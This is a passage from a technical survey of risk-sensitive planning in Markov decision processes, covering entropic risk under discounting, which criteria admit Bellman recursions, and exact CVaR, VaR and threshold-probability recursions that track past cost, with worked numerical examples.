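Some deterministic Markov policy is still optimal, as *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes, but the best action in a state can change with time. Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, showed that optimal policies exist for this criterion and need not be stationary. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz retell Jaquette's example in rewards. Subtracting each payoff from 5 turns it into a choice between two costs, which the operator faces again in every round. A coin toss costs 1 or 5 with equal probability, for a mean of 3. A capped option costs 4 with probability 0.9 and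 nothing otherwise, for a mean of 3.6. Each round counts for a quarter of the one before, so the risk parameter also falls by a factor of four per round. Starting from $\beta = 1$, the entropic risk of each option, before discounting, is:

| Round | Parameter | Coin toss | Capped option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.33 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.48 | 3.74 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 3.12 | 3.64 |
| Limit | 0 | 3.00 | 3.60 |

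She takes the capped option once and tosses the coin in every later round. Her preference switches at a parameter of about 0.456. If she re-solved the problem in round two with $\beta$ reset to 1, she would take the capped option again, so she will follow the original plan only if she keeps discounting to the original start date.

The best policy eventually stops changing because the criterion converges to expected cost. By Hoeffding's lemma, the entropic risk of a cost with range $R$ exceeds its mean by at most $bR^2/8$ at parameter $b$. The discounted total has a range of at most $R = (g_{\max} - g_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, and the parameter at step $t$ is $\beta\gamma^t$, so the excess is at most $\beta\gamma^t R^2/8$, which tends to zero. If one action in a state has strictly the lowest expected cost, the excess eventually becomes too small to change which action is best. If several actions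 tie, the choice depends on the variance of the total cost, and then on higher moments if the variances also tie. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit Jaquette with the proof for all finite-state MDPs and add that the result can fail with infinitely many states.

The same bound makes the infinite recursion computable. With step costs between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1.65$, an analyst can insert the ordinary expected-cost values at step 37 and work backwards, and the error at the start is below 0.01.

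### Keeping β fixed at every step

A time-dependent policy needs a separate table for each step until it settles. Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, trace a simpler alternative to work by Porteus in 1975. It discounts the next value but leaves the risk parameter alone:

$$U(s) = \min_a \mathrm{ERM}_\beta\bigl(g(s,a,s') + \gamma\,U(s')\bigr).$$

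Changing $U$ by at most $d$ in every state changes the right-hand side by at most $\gamma d$, so repeated substitution converges to the unique solution from any starting guess. Time does not appear in this equation, so the minimising actions form a stationary policy. Economists use this version widely in models of growth and saving, and *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* studies how many samples a learner needs to solve it.

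However, $U$ is not the entropic risk of the discounted total. For costs it is an upper bound. The proof needs the fact that $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z)$ never falls as $\beta$ rises. For $0 < b < \beta$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$E\bigl[e^{\beta Z}\bigr] = E\bigl[(e^{bZ})^{\beta/b}\bigr] \ge \bigl(E[e^{bZ}]\bigr)^{\beta/b},$$

and taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ gives $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z) \ge \mathrm{ERM}_b(Z)$.

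Now let $V_n(s;b)$ and $U_n(s)$ be the two values with $n$ steps to go. The claim is that $V_n(s;b) \le U_n(s)$ for every $b \le \beta$. With no steps left both are zero. If the claim holds for $n$, it holds in particular at the parameter $b\gamma$, so

$$V_{n+1}(s;b) = \min_a \mathrm{ERM}_b\bigl(g + \gamma V_n(s';b\gamma)\bigr) \le \min_a \mathrm{ERM}_b\bigl(g + \gamma U_n(s')\bigr) \le \min_a \mathrm{ERM}_\beta\bigl(g + \gamma U_n(s')\bigr) = U_{n+1}(s).$$

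The first inequality holds because the risk measure is monotone in the cost, and the second because it is monotone in $\beta$. Letting $n$ grow gives $V(s;\beta) \le U(s)$. The same argument without the minimum applies to any single policy.

In Jaquette's example the two criteria give the following values:

| Policy | Entropic risk, $\beta = 1$ | Fixed-β value, $\beta = 1$ | Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.5$ | Fixed-β value, $\beta = 0.5$ |
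|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped option once, then the coin | 5.03 | 5.34 | 4.89 | 5.11 |
| Always the capped option | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.04 | 5.09 |
| Always the coin | 5.45 | 5.77 | 4.93 | 5.16 |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the criteria disagree even about the two stationary policies. Always tossing the coin has the lower entropic risk, while the capped option has the lower fixed-β value. (For the capped option at $\beta = 1$, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report 1.4035 in rewards, which is 5.26 in costs. They apply the risk measure before the discount factor, which amounts to using $\beta/\gamma$ in the recursion above.)

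The bound can be much looser than in this table. Suppose the only risk is a failure at step 20 that has probability 0.01 and costs 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The entropic risk of the discounted cost is 0.017, and the fixed-β value is 0.22, about 13 times as much. The fixed-β value is larger because the recursion applies the risk measure to the full cost of 10 and then discounts the result.

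Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* that the fixed-β operators are contractions, and give two learning algorithms that converge to the solution. The May version of the paper also claims that each stationary policy's fixed-β value equals its exponential utility. This is false, because always taking the capped option in the table gives 5.13 on one criterion and 5.20 on the other. The proof of this claim uses Jensen's inequality in both directions, but only the direction that gives the upper bound is valid.

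Naskar and colleagues, who include three of the four authors, describe the earlier paper as showing that the criteria can rank stationary policies differently, so a later version may have corrected the claim. They also report a bound on the gap. It applies to MDPs with an absorbing state and nonnegative rewards, in which every stationary policy eventually reaches that state. Write $X$ for the lowest expected exponential $E[e^{-\beta R}]$ of the discounted reward $R$ that a stationary policy can achieve, and $x$ for the corresponding fixed-β quantity. Then

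$$0 \le x - X \le K(1-\gamma),$$

where $K$ bounds the expected time to absorption. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if $K$ is well below $1/(1-\gamma)$. And because it requires nonnegative rewards, it does not cover a problem in which every step has a cost. The paper's main new results are convergence rates for the two algorithms.

The fixed-β policy may still be better for an operator who fears catastrophe. Thoppe and colleagues give an example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and an initial $\beta$ of 0.111. In the good state, a safe action costs nothing, while a risky action earns 1 but leads with probability 0.01 to a bad state that costs 10 per step for ever. Minimising expected cost selects the risky action, and the fixed-β recursion always selects the safe one. Solving the discounted entropic recursion with the same numbers gives the safe action for the first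 38 steps and the risky one from then on, so the operator eventually enters the bad state with probability one. The recursion permits this because discounting reduces a permanent loss worth 100 on arrival to only 1.8 at the start if it comes 38 steps later.

Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, object to discounting on similar grounds. Discounting models interest on investments, and they point out that human life often earns no such interest. If $c$ is a catastrophic level of undiscounted cost, a low entropic risk of the discounted total gives little protection against late losses.

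### Long-run average cost

Without discounting, a process that never stops usually has an infinite total cost, but its entropic risk per step can still converge. Fix a stationary policy and let $c(s)$ be the cost of a step in state $s$. The matrix of the exponential recursion is then

$$M(s,s') = p(s' \mid s)\,e^{\beta c(s)}.$$

After $n$ steps the expected exponentials are the entries of $M^n\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. If every state can reach every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem says that the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $M$ is positive and has an eigenvector $h$ with only positive entries. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ lies between two positive multiples of $h$, so $M^n\mathbf{1}$ lies between the same multiples of $\lambda^n h$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta n$ removes the constants:

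$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(\text{cost of } n \text{ steps}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\lambda.$$

If the operator can choose actions, the corresponding equation is $\lambda h(s) = \min_a e^{\beta c(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s')$, and the minimising actions form an optimal stationary policy.

This rate depends strongly on how long bad periods last. Suppose a machine spends 1 per cent of its time in a bad state, which costs 1 per step. If the steps are independent, the rate at $\beta = 1.65$ is 0.025 per step, as in the earlier example of 100 small risks. If instead the machine stays bad from one step to the next with probability 0.9, but enters the bad state less often so that the average cost is still 0.01 per step, the rate rises to 0.936. The trajectory that stays bad throughout contributes about $(0.9\,e^{\beta})^n$ to the expected exponential over $n$ steps, which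 on its own gives a rate of $1 + \log(0.9)/\beta = 0.936$. But the chance that a bad period lasts 1,000 steps is below $10^{-45}$, so the rate is a poor guide to what is likely to happen over any realistic horizon.

Even a state that the process is certain to leave permanently can dominate in this way. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that the optimal rate may then depend on the starting state, which does not happen with expected average cost.

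### Infinite values in total-cost problems

Suppose that a process costs 1 per step and ends after each step with probability $q$. The total cost $N$ is the number of steps, which equals $n$ with probability $(1-q)^{n-1}q$, and

$$E\bigl[e^{\beta N}\bigr] = q\,e^{\beta}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\bigl[(1-q)\,e^{\beta}\bigr]^{n-1}.$$

The series converges only if $(1-q)e^{\beta} < 1$. In that case

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(N) = 1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-(1-q)e^{\beta}},$$

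and the value becomes infinite at $\beta = -\log(1-q)$. For $q = 0.5$ the mean is 2, and the entropic risk is 2.11 at $\beta = 0.1$, 3.09 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 8.35 at $\beta = 0.69$. It is infinite from $\beta = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. For $q = 0.01$ it is infinite from about 0.01.

The value can be infinite even when a catastrophic total is unlikely. With $q = 0.5$, the chance that the total exceeds 20 is about one in a million and does not depend on $\beta$. The value is infinite because the probability of a long run shrinks more slowly than the exponential grows.

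Infinite values also make policies impossible to compare. Liu and Koenig consider two actions that each reach the goal with probability 0.5 per attempt, at costs of 1 and 2 per attempt. At $\beta = \log 2$ both have infinite value, so an optimiser may choose either, although the first has a lower total cost for every possible number of attempts. Both policies reach the goal with probability one, so certain termination does not guarantee a finite value.

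A programmer who solves the Bellman equation as a linear system may miss the problem. For the loop, the equation is $W = e^{\beta}[\,q + (1-q)W\,]$. At $q = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, its solution is $W \approx -3.8$, which cannot be the expectation of a positive quantity.

*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, by Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, gives conditions under which the total-cost problem has a stationary solution. The MDP must be transient, and the optimal value at the chosen $\beta$ must be finite. Transient means that under every stationary deterministic policy, the expected number of visits to each non-terminal state is finite. Under these conditions, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal among all policies, including history-dependent ones, and its value is the unique solution of the exponential Bellman equation. The loop shows why the second condition is necessary,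 since it is transient for every positive $q$ but its value can still be infinite.

The paper also proves that a stationary policy can have a finite value only if the matrix with entries $p(s' \mid s)\,e^{\beta g}$, restricted to non-terminal states, has a spectral radius (the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue) below 1. For the loop, this condition is $(1-q)e^{\beta} < 1$. Earlier results required all step costs to have the same sign, but these conditions also allow a mixture of costs and gains.

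Under expected cost, discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to continuing with probability $\gamma$ after each step. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik show that this equivalence fails under entropic risk. In their example, each step costs 0.2 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The discounted total is always 2, so its entropic risk is 2 at every $\beta$. If the process instead stops with probability 0.1 after each step, the mean total is still 2, but the entropic risk is 2.91 at $\beta = 0.3$, 6.06 at $\beta = 0.5$, and infinite once $\beta$ reaches about 0.527. Discounting removes the risk of a long run, so an operator whose process may actually stop at any step should model the stopping explicitly.

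## Which objectives a Bellman recursion can optimise

Expected cost and entropic risk each have a recursion on the original states. Marthe and colleagues found that they are the only continuous criteria a backward recursion can optimise in every finite-horizon MDP without discounting. The theorem rests on several premises, and some useful criteria fall outside them, so the summary people often give, "only entropic risk is tractable", is too broad.

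### A recursion that stores whole distributions

The ordinary recursion stores one number per state. A criterion might fail only because one number carries too little information, so Marthe and colleagues let the recursion store the full distribution of the remaining cost. This is the idealised form of distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the distribution of the total reward instead of only its mean.

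Let $\rho$ be the criterion, a function that assigns a number to each distribution of cost, with lower being better. Let $\nu_t(s)$ be the stored distribution for state $s$ at time $t$. At the end, the remaining cost is 0 for certain. At earlier times, action $a$ leads to the distribution

$$\eta_t(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\;\tau_{g(s,a,s')}\,\nu_{t+1}(s'),$$

where $\tau_c$ shifts a distribution upwards by $c$. The recursion computes $\rho(\eta_t(s,a))$ for every action, stores the distribution with the lowest value as $\nu_t(s)$ and discards the rest. The criterion is Bellman optimisable if the stored distributions are optimal at every state and step of every MDP.

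The recursion can go wrong when it discards an action. It compares two actions in $s$ before computing the probability of reaching $s$, the outcomes if the process goes elsewhere, or the cost accumulated on the way to $s$. The same action must therefore be better whatever these turn out to be.

### Independence and translation

Suppose the process reaches a state $L$ with probability $\lambda$ and a state $R$ otherwise. In $L$, the operator chooses between two actions with cost distributions $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. In $R$ she has no choice, and the cost has distribution $\nu_3$. If $\rho(\nu_1) \le \rho(\nu_2)$, the recursion may keep $\nu_1$, and the total cost then has distribution $\lambda\nu_1 + (1-\lambda)\nu_3$. For this to be optimal, $\rho$ must satisfy

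$$\rho(\nu_1) \le \rho(\nu_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; \rho\bigl(\lambda\nu_1 + (1-\lambda)\nu_3\bigr) \le \rho\bigl(\lambda\nu_2 + (1-\lambda)\nu_3\bigr).$$

Such an MDP exists for any three distributions and any $\lambda$, so the condition must hold for all of them. This is the independence property. (The published lemma has strict inequalities, which cannot hold at $\lambda = 0$. Its proof establishes the weak form given here.)

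Now suppose that the process first pays a fixed cost $c$ and then reaches the choice between $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. The recursion again compares the two without $c$, so it can be right only if

$$\rho(\nu_1) \le \rho(\nu_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; \rho(\tau_c\nu_1) \le \rho(\tau_c\nu_2).$$

This is the translation property. It requires only that the shift leave the ranking unchanged. Entropic risk and CVaR satisfy the stronger condition that the shift raises their values by exactly $c$.

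### From independence to expected utility

The theorem has one more premise, continuity. Marthe and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Moving a probability of 0.001 from a cost of 0 to a cost of 10 is a change of 0.01. A criterion is continuous if small changes of this kind have small effects on its value. (The costs must lie in a bounded range, as they do in a finite MDP with a fixed horizon. Without a bound, entropic risk itself is not continuous, because a very large cost can have a negligible mean and a huge exponential.)

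Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that independence and continuity together imply that $\rho$ ranks distributions by the expectation of some function $f$ of the cost. The idea is to convert every distribution into a lottery between two fixed outcomes. Let costs lie between 0 and $M$, with $M$ worse than 0. A lottery that costs $M$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise gets steadily worse as $p$ rises. By continuity, for each sure cost $x$ some probability $f(x)$ makes the lottery exactly as bad as $x$. By independence, replacing an outcome with an equally bad lottery does not change the value of the whole distribution. Replacing every outcome of $C$ this way leaves a single lottery that costs $M$ with probability $E[f(C)]$ and 0 otherwise, so $C$ is better when $E[f(C)]$ is lower.

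### From translation to the exponential

For an expected-utility maximiser, the translation property is the premise of constant risk sensitivity behind entropic risk, so only linear and exponential functions remain. Marthe and colleagues reach this conclusion by pricing small coin tosses. Let $\varphi(h)$ be the sure cost that is exactly as bad as a fair toss between 0 and $h$. By the translation property, the two remain equally bad after any past cost $x$:

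$$\tfrac12\bigl[f(x) + f(x+h)\bigr] = f\bigl(x + \varphi(h)\bigr) \quad\text{for all } x.$$

Differentiating twice in $h$ and setting $h = 0$ gives $f'' = \beta f'$ with $\beta = 4\varphi''(0)$. Only straight lines and exponentials solve this equation. The theorem also allows negative $\beta$, which corresponds to risk-seeking.

(The derivation assumes that $f$ is smooth. This loses nothing, because the coin-toss equation is linear in $f$ and holds at every $x$, so any smooth local average of $f$ satisfies it with the same $\varphi$.)

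For small $h$, the expansion of $\varphi$ is $h/2 + \beta h^2/8$. How much more than $h/2$ an operator would accept as a certain cost to avoid one small coin toss therefore determines $\beta$, and with it her attitude to every other risk, including catastrophic ones. An operator may reasonably refuse to infer so much from small stakes.

### One decision, three reversals

A single decision is enough to show CVaR, VaR and threshold probability failing. The operator can gamble, which costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, or pay 1.5 for certain. A fair coin decides beforehand whether she faces this decision at all:

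```
         prob. 1/2
start --+-----------> end: total cost 0
        |
        |  prob. 1/2               +-- gamble --> cost 0 or 2, prob. 1/2 each
        +-----------> decision ----+
                                   +-- pay -----> cost 1.5 for certain
```

With CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, the gamble has a CVaR of 2 in the decision state, because the worst half of its outcomes costs 2. The recursion therefore discards it in favour of the sure payment of 1.5. Seen from the start, a plan to pay costs 1.5 with probability one half and has a CVaR of 1.5. A plan to gamble costs 2 with probability one quarter, which gives a CVaR of $0.25 \times 2/0.5 = 1$. The recursion has therefore discarded the plan that is better when judged from the start.

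The reversal happens because the "worst half" covers different outcomes at the start and at the decision. At the start, it is the entire branch that leads to the decision, so CVaR compares the two actions by their averages on that branch, 1 and 1.5. At the decision, it is only the bad half of that branch, so an operator who planned to gamble will want to switch to the other action.

In the example for VaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, the upper branch costs 2 instead of 0. In the decision state, the gamble has a VaR of 0, because its cost exceeds 0 with probability exactly one half, and the payment has a VaR of 1.5, so the recursion chooses the gamble. Measured from the start, however, gambling has a VaR of 2, because the total cost is 2 with probability three quarters, while paying has a VaR of 1.5.

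Threshold probability is an expectation, so mixing cannot reverse its ranking of two options, but past cost can. If the catastrophic level is 2, the gamble reaches it with probability one half and the payment never does, so the payment is better. After a past cost of 0.5, the gamble still reaches 2 with probability one half, but the payment now reaches it for certain, so the gamble is better.

Entropic risk prefers the gamble if $\beta$ is below about 1.22 and the payment if it is above, in all of these situations.

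| Criterion | Independence | Translation | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic risk | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR, $0 < \alpha < 1$ | no | yes | yes |
| VaR | no | yes | no |
| Threshold probability | yes | no | no |
| Worst case | yes | yes | no |

When a property fails, the recursion goes wrong in some MDP, but it may still be right in a particular one. In the pump problem at $\alpha = 0.05$, replacing a worn pump has a lower VaR and a lower CVaR than running it, so both recursions choose to replace it and then choose the service at the start. This policy has the lowest possible CVaR, but its VaR is 0.2, while skipping the service and running the pump has a VaR of 0.

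### Evaluating a policy is easier than choosing one

In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) instead fix a policy and ask which statistics of its total reward a recursion can compute. They call a set of statistics Bellman closed if its values in a state can be computed from the step reward, the discount factor and the values of the same statistics in the next states, using the same rule for every MDP.

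The mean and the second moment form such a set. In costs and without discounting, the second moment satisfies

$$M_2(s) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,g^2 + 2g\,M_1(s') + M_2(s')\,\bigr],$$

where $M_1$ is the mean, so a programmer can compute the variance of any fixed policy in one backward pass. But the second moment is not Bellman optimisable. A cost of 2.5 with probability 0.4 has a second moment of 2.5 and a sure cost of 1.5 has 2.25. After a past cost of 1, the figures are 5.5 and 6.25, and the ranking reverses.

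For statistics of the form $E[h(C)]$, Rowland and colleagues prove that the only finite Bellman-closed sets are, up to linear combination, the first $L$ moments for some $L$. Closedness requires that shifting any of the functions $h$ gives a combination of the same functions and a constant. Engert proved in 1970 that finite families with this property consist of combinations of terms $x^\ell e^{\lambda x}$. Discounting rules out the exponentials because it turns $e^{\lambda x}$ into $e^{\lambda\gamma x}$, which is a different function for every $\gamma$, and a finite family cannot contain them all. This is the algebraic reason discounted entropic risk needs a new parameter at every step.

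Without discounting, the exponentials remain, and Marthe and colleagues prove that for any fixed $\lambda$ the terms up to a given power $L$ are Bellman closed, so one backward pass can compute both $E[e^{\beta C}]$ and $E[C e^{\beta C}]$. Dividing the second by the first gives the expected cost under the entropic adversary's worst distribution, which was 5.00 in the example of 100 small risks.

Quantiles are not Bellman closed. Suppose a process moves to one of two states with equal probability. If the remaining cost is uniform between 0 and 1 in one state and between 1 and 2 in the other, the two medians are 0.5 and 1.5 and the overall median is 1. If the remaining cost is instead exactly 0.5 in one state and exactly 1.5 in the other, the two medians are unchanged, but the overall median is 0.5 under the definition of VaR used here. The overall median therefore cannot be computed from the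 two states' medians alone. Rowland and colleagues construct a version of this example for any finite number of evenly spaced quantiles, and *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves the stronger result that no additional statistics can make quantiles Bellman closed. It also notes that the maximum and minimum are Bellman closed even though neither is an expectation.

### Time consistency without an MDP

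Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove a similar theorem with no actions or policies at all. They consider a family of risk measures $\rho_0, \rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$, where $\rho_t$ gives the risk of a cost in light of what has happened up to time $t$. Each measure is monotone, assigns 0 to a cost of 0, and rises by $m$ if the cost rises by an amount $m$ already known at that time. They also require $\rho_0$ to be law invariant and add two conditions, stated here for costs:

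- Time consistency: $\rho_0(C) = \rho_0(\rho_t(C))$ for every $t$, so replacing a cost by its later risk value does not change its risk today.
- Relevance: a positive cost that occurs with positive probability has positive risk.

The only families that satisfy all of this are the entropic risk measures, including expected cost at $\beta = 0$ and the worst case at $\beta = \infty$. The proof also starts from small coin tosses. The risk assigned to a toss between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ determines a value of $\beta$. Stopping a random walk of such tosses at suitable times can approximate the distribution of any bounded cost. Time consistency gives the risk of the stopped walk, and law invariance transfers that risk to the original cost.

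Kupper and Schachermayer also prove a version without the condition on adding known amounts. Under some continuity conditions, the remaining measures are the certainty equivalents of expected utility, with any strictly increasing continuous utility function. Time consistency thus has the same effect as independence in the MDP theorem, and the condition on known amounts has the same effect as translation.

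Expected cost and the worst case are the only coherent risk measures in this family. An operator who requires coherence, law invariance and time consistency together must therefore use either expected cost, which ignores the spread of the cost, or the worst case, which ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is.

The original theorem assumes an infinite horizon with fresh randomness at every step. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that two periods are enough and that the proof needs neither convexity nor continuity.

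| | Marthe and colleagues | Rowland and colleagues | Kupper and Schachermayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | find the best policy in every MDP | evaluate any fixed policy | keep risk values consistent over time |
| What the recursion stores | the full distribution | a finite set of expectations | one risk value for each situation |
| Main premises | the criterion depends only on the distribution and is continuous | each statistic is an expectation | law invariance, time consistency, relevance, known amounts add |
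| Discounting | no | yes | no |
| What remains | expected cost, exponential utility | moments | expected cost, entropic risk, worst case |

### What the theorems leave open

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* cites all three results for the claim that only entropic risk has a recursion like Bellman's, and later calls it the only risk measure that can be optimised efficiently in MDPs. This is too strong, and the worst case is the simplest exception. Its recursion is

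$$V_t(s) = \min_a \max_{s'\,:\,p(s' \mid s,a) > 0} \bigl[\,g(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\,\bigr],$$

which is as easy to compute as the ordinary one. The theorem of Marthe and colleagues does not cover it because the worst case is discontinuous: a cost of 10 with probability $10^{-9}$ has the same value as a certain cost of 10. If the computed value is below $c$, then $P(C \ge c) = 0$ under the model, which is the strongest guarantee possible. But in many problems every policy has some chance of catastrophe, and the worst case cannot then tell a chance of one in a billion from a chance of one half. Continuity matters only for this last step of the classification. Independence and translation are necessary for discontinuous criteria too, so VaR and threshold probability remain excluded.

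All three theorems also concern a recursion on the original states. If the state records the past cost, the translation property is no longer needed, and every expected utility, including threshold probability, has a recursion. Marthe and colleagues accept that this is consistent with their theorem and note that the resulting algorithms need much more computation. Past cost is also no obstacle if the process incurs no cost until its last step, since there is then no past cost for the operator to account for.

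Nested risk measures avoid the restriction to the entropic family by giving up law invariance. Suppose the operator pays 2 only if two successive fair coins both land heads. Applying CVaR with $\alpha = 0.5$ at each toss gives 2. If a single draw with probability one quarter decides the payment, the value is 1, although the cost has the same distribution. Beiglböck and colleagues argue that ordinary law invariance is too strong a requirement here because it ignores when the operator learns the outcome. They propose a weaker condition that lets the value depend on how information arrives as well as on the distribution. Under this condition and a mild regularity assumption, the relevant time-consistent measures are exactly those that apply some law-invariant measure at each step, a class much larger than the entropic family. This result does not establish whether the value of such a measure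 is informative about $P(C \ge c)$.

Nor do the theorems prove that optimising CVaR or VaR is computationally hard. They exclude one kind of algorithm, and only for exact answers. For a fixed policy, a recursion can approximate the whole distribution of cost by $N$ equally likely values. Marthe and colleagues prove that the resulting error in CVaR is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{T\,\Delta}{2N},$$

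where $\Delta$ is the length of the range of possible total costs. In an experiment with 70 steps and $N = 1{,}000$, the error grew with the square of the horizon, as the bound predicts, but the bound had to be scaled down by a factor of 5 to match it. The guarantee can be expensive. For the 100 small risks at $\alpha = 0.05$, an error of at most 0.1 requires a million values, while the exact distribution has only 101. The approximation is more useful when step costs are irregular amounts, because the number of possible totals can then grow exponentially with the number of steps.

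However, approximating each policy's distribution well does not ensure that the recursion chooses the best policy. In the gamble example, the recursion uses the exact distributions and still discards the better plan. Distributional reinforcement learning algorithms that choose actions by the CVaR of the remaining reward have the same defect. Marthe and colleagues note that such algorithms sometimes reach a higher average reward in practice, perhaps because the changed criterion makes them explore differently, but a higher average is not evidence that they minimise the CVaR of the total.

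## Static CVaR and quantiles need a record of past cost

CVaR, VaR and threshold probability all have exact recursions if the state records past cost. For CVaR, the operator must also fix a target at the start, because the adversary has one probability budget for the whole trajectory and can use it in any branch.

### One budget for all branches

The dual form of CVaR caps the adversary's weights at $1/\alpha$. Equivalently, the adversary may mark outcomes with a total probability of $\alpha$, and CVaR is the highest average cost over the marked outcomes. Suppose the first step leads to state $s$ with probability $p_s$, and the adversary marks a share $y_s$ of that branch. Within the branch it marks the worst outcomes, so their average cost is the branch's own CVaR at level $y_s$. Therefore

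$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{y}\ \sum_s \frac{p_s\,y_s}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{y_s}(C \mid s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s p_s\,y_s = \alpha,\quad 0 \le y_s \le 1.$$

Hau and colleagues credit this formula to Pflug and Pichler and give a short proof of it. The share $y_s$ is the risk level in state $s$. At level 1 the adversary marks the whole branch, so only the branch's mean matters. Near level 0, only its worst outcome matters.

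The risk level in one branch depends on the costs in the others. In the coin example of the previous section, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the side of the coin that avoids the decision costs nothing. The adversary marks the whole decision branch, so the best plan is to gamble on 0 or 2 instead of paying 1.5. If the side that avoids the decision costs 1.2 instead, gambling has a CVaR of $(0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 1.2)/0.5 = 1.6$ and paying has a CVaR of 1.5, so she should plan to pay.

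The two versions are identical from the decision state onward, so a recursion that depends only on that state and what follows it cannot give both answers. A record of past cost alone does not distinguish them either, because the operator has incurred no cost before the decision in either version.

### Fixing the target first

Bäuerle and Ott solved this problem in 2011. They start from the formula for CVaR as a minimum over a level $w$. An operator who also minimises over policies can carry out the two minimisations in either order:

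$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_w \Bigl\{\,w + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\min_\pi E\bigl[(C-w)^+\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

With $w$ fixed, the inner problem minimises the expectation of a function of the total cost. The tower property holds for it, and past cost is the only remaining obstacle. So let the state include the remaining budget $b$, which is $w$ minus the cost so far, and let $F_t(s,b)$ be the lowest expected amount by which the remaining cost exceeds $b$. Then

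$$F_T(s,b) = (-b)^+, \qquad F_t(s,b) = \min_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,F_{t+1}\bigl(s',\,b - g(s,a,s')\bigr).$$

This is an ordinary expected-cost recursion on a larger state space, so there is an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the time, the state and the budget. The lowest CVaR is the minimum of $w + F_0(s_0,w)/\alpha$ over $w$. For any fixed policy, the best $w$ is the VaR of its total cost. In a finite MDP, this VaR is one of the possible total costs, so the operator only has to try those values.

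In the coin example, with a budget of 0 in the decision state, the gamble has an expected excess of 1 and the payment has an excess of 1.5, so the gamble is better. With a budget of 1.2, the figures are 0.4 and 0.3, so the payment is better. The best target at the start is $w = 0$ if the other side of the coin costs nothing and $w = 1.2$ if it costs 1.2. The target therefore contains information about the other branch that the decision state lacks.

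The operator must keep this target, because re-solving the problem at the time of the decision would raise the target to 1.5 and could cause the reversal described earlier. Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024), in *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, call policies that keep their target in this way "pre-committed".

If step costs are never negative, an operator who minimises static CVaR becomes risk-neutral once the total cost has passed her target. Every further unit of cost then adds one unit to the excess over the target, so she minimises expected cost from that point on.

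The same method covers a whole family of criteria that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call optimized certainty equivalents. For costs they have the form

$$\min_w \bigl\{\,w + E[\ell(C-w)]\,\bigr\},$$

where $\ell$ is a convex, non-decreasing penalty. CVaR uses $\ell(x) = x^+/\alpha$, and entropic risk uses $\ell(x) = (e^{\beta x}-1)/\beta$. With the exponential penalty, past cost drops out as before, so the operator can leave the budget out of the state.

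### Threshold probability and VaR

For threshold probability the target is the catastrophic level $c$ itself, so there is no outer search. Let $b$ be $c$ minus the cost so far, and let $H_t(s,b)$ be the lowest probability that the remaining cost reaches $b$. At the end, $H_T(s,b)$ is 1 if $b \le 0$ and 0 otherwise. At earlier times,

$$H_t(s,b) = \min_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,H_{t+1}\bigl(s',\,b - g(s,a,s')\bigr).$$

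Suppose an operator faces three rounds. In each she either pays 1 or tosses a fair coin that costs 0 or 2, and a total of 3 is catastrophic. The process has only one state, so a Markov policy can depend on nothing but the round. The recursion gives the following probabilities of catastrophe, with the best action in brackets:

| Budget left | 1 round left | 2 rounds left | 3 rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
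| 1 | 0.5 (toss) | 0.75 (toss) | 0.875 (toss) |
| 2 | 0 (pay) | 0.5 (either) | 0.75 (either) |
| 3 | 0 (either) | 0 (pay) | 0.375 (toss) |

She starts with a budget of 3 and tosses the coin. If the toss costs nothing, she pays 1 twice and finishes safely with a total of 2. If it costs 2, she avoids catastrophe only if the next two tosses are both free. Her probability of catastrophe is 0.375, compared with at least 0.5 for any plan that ignores past cost.

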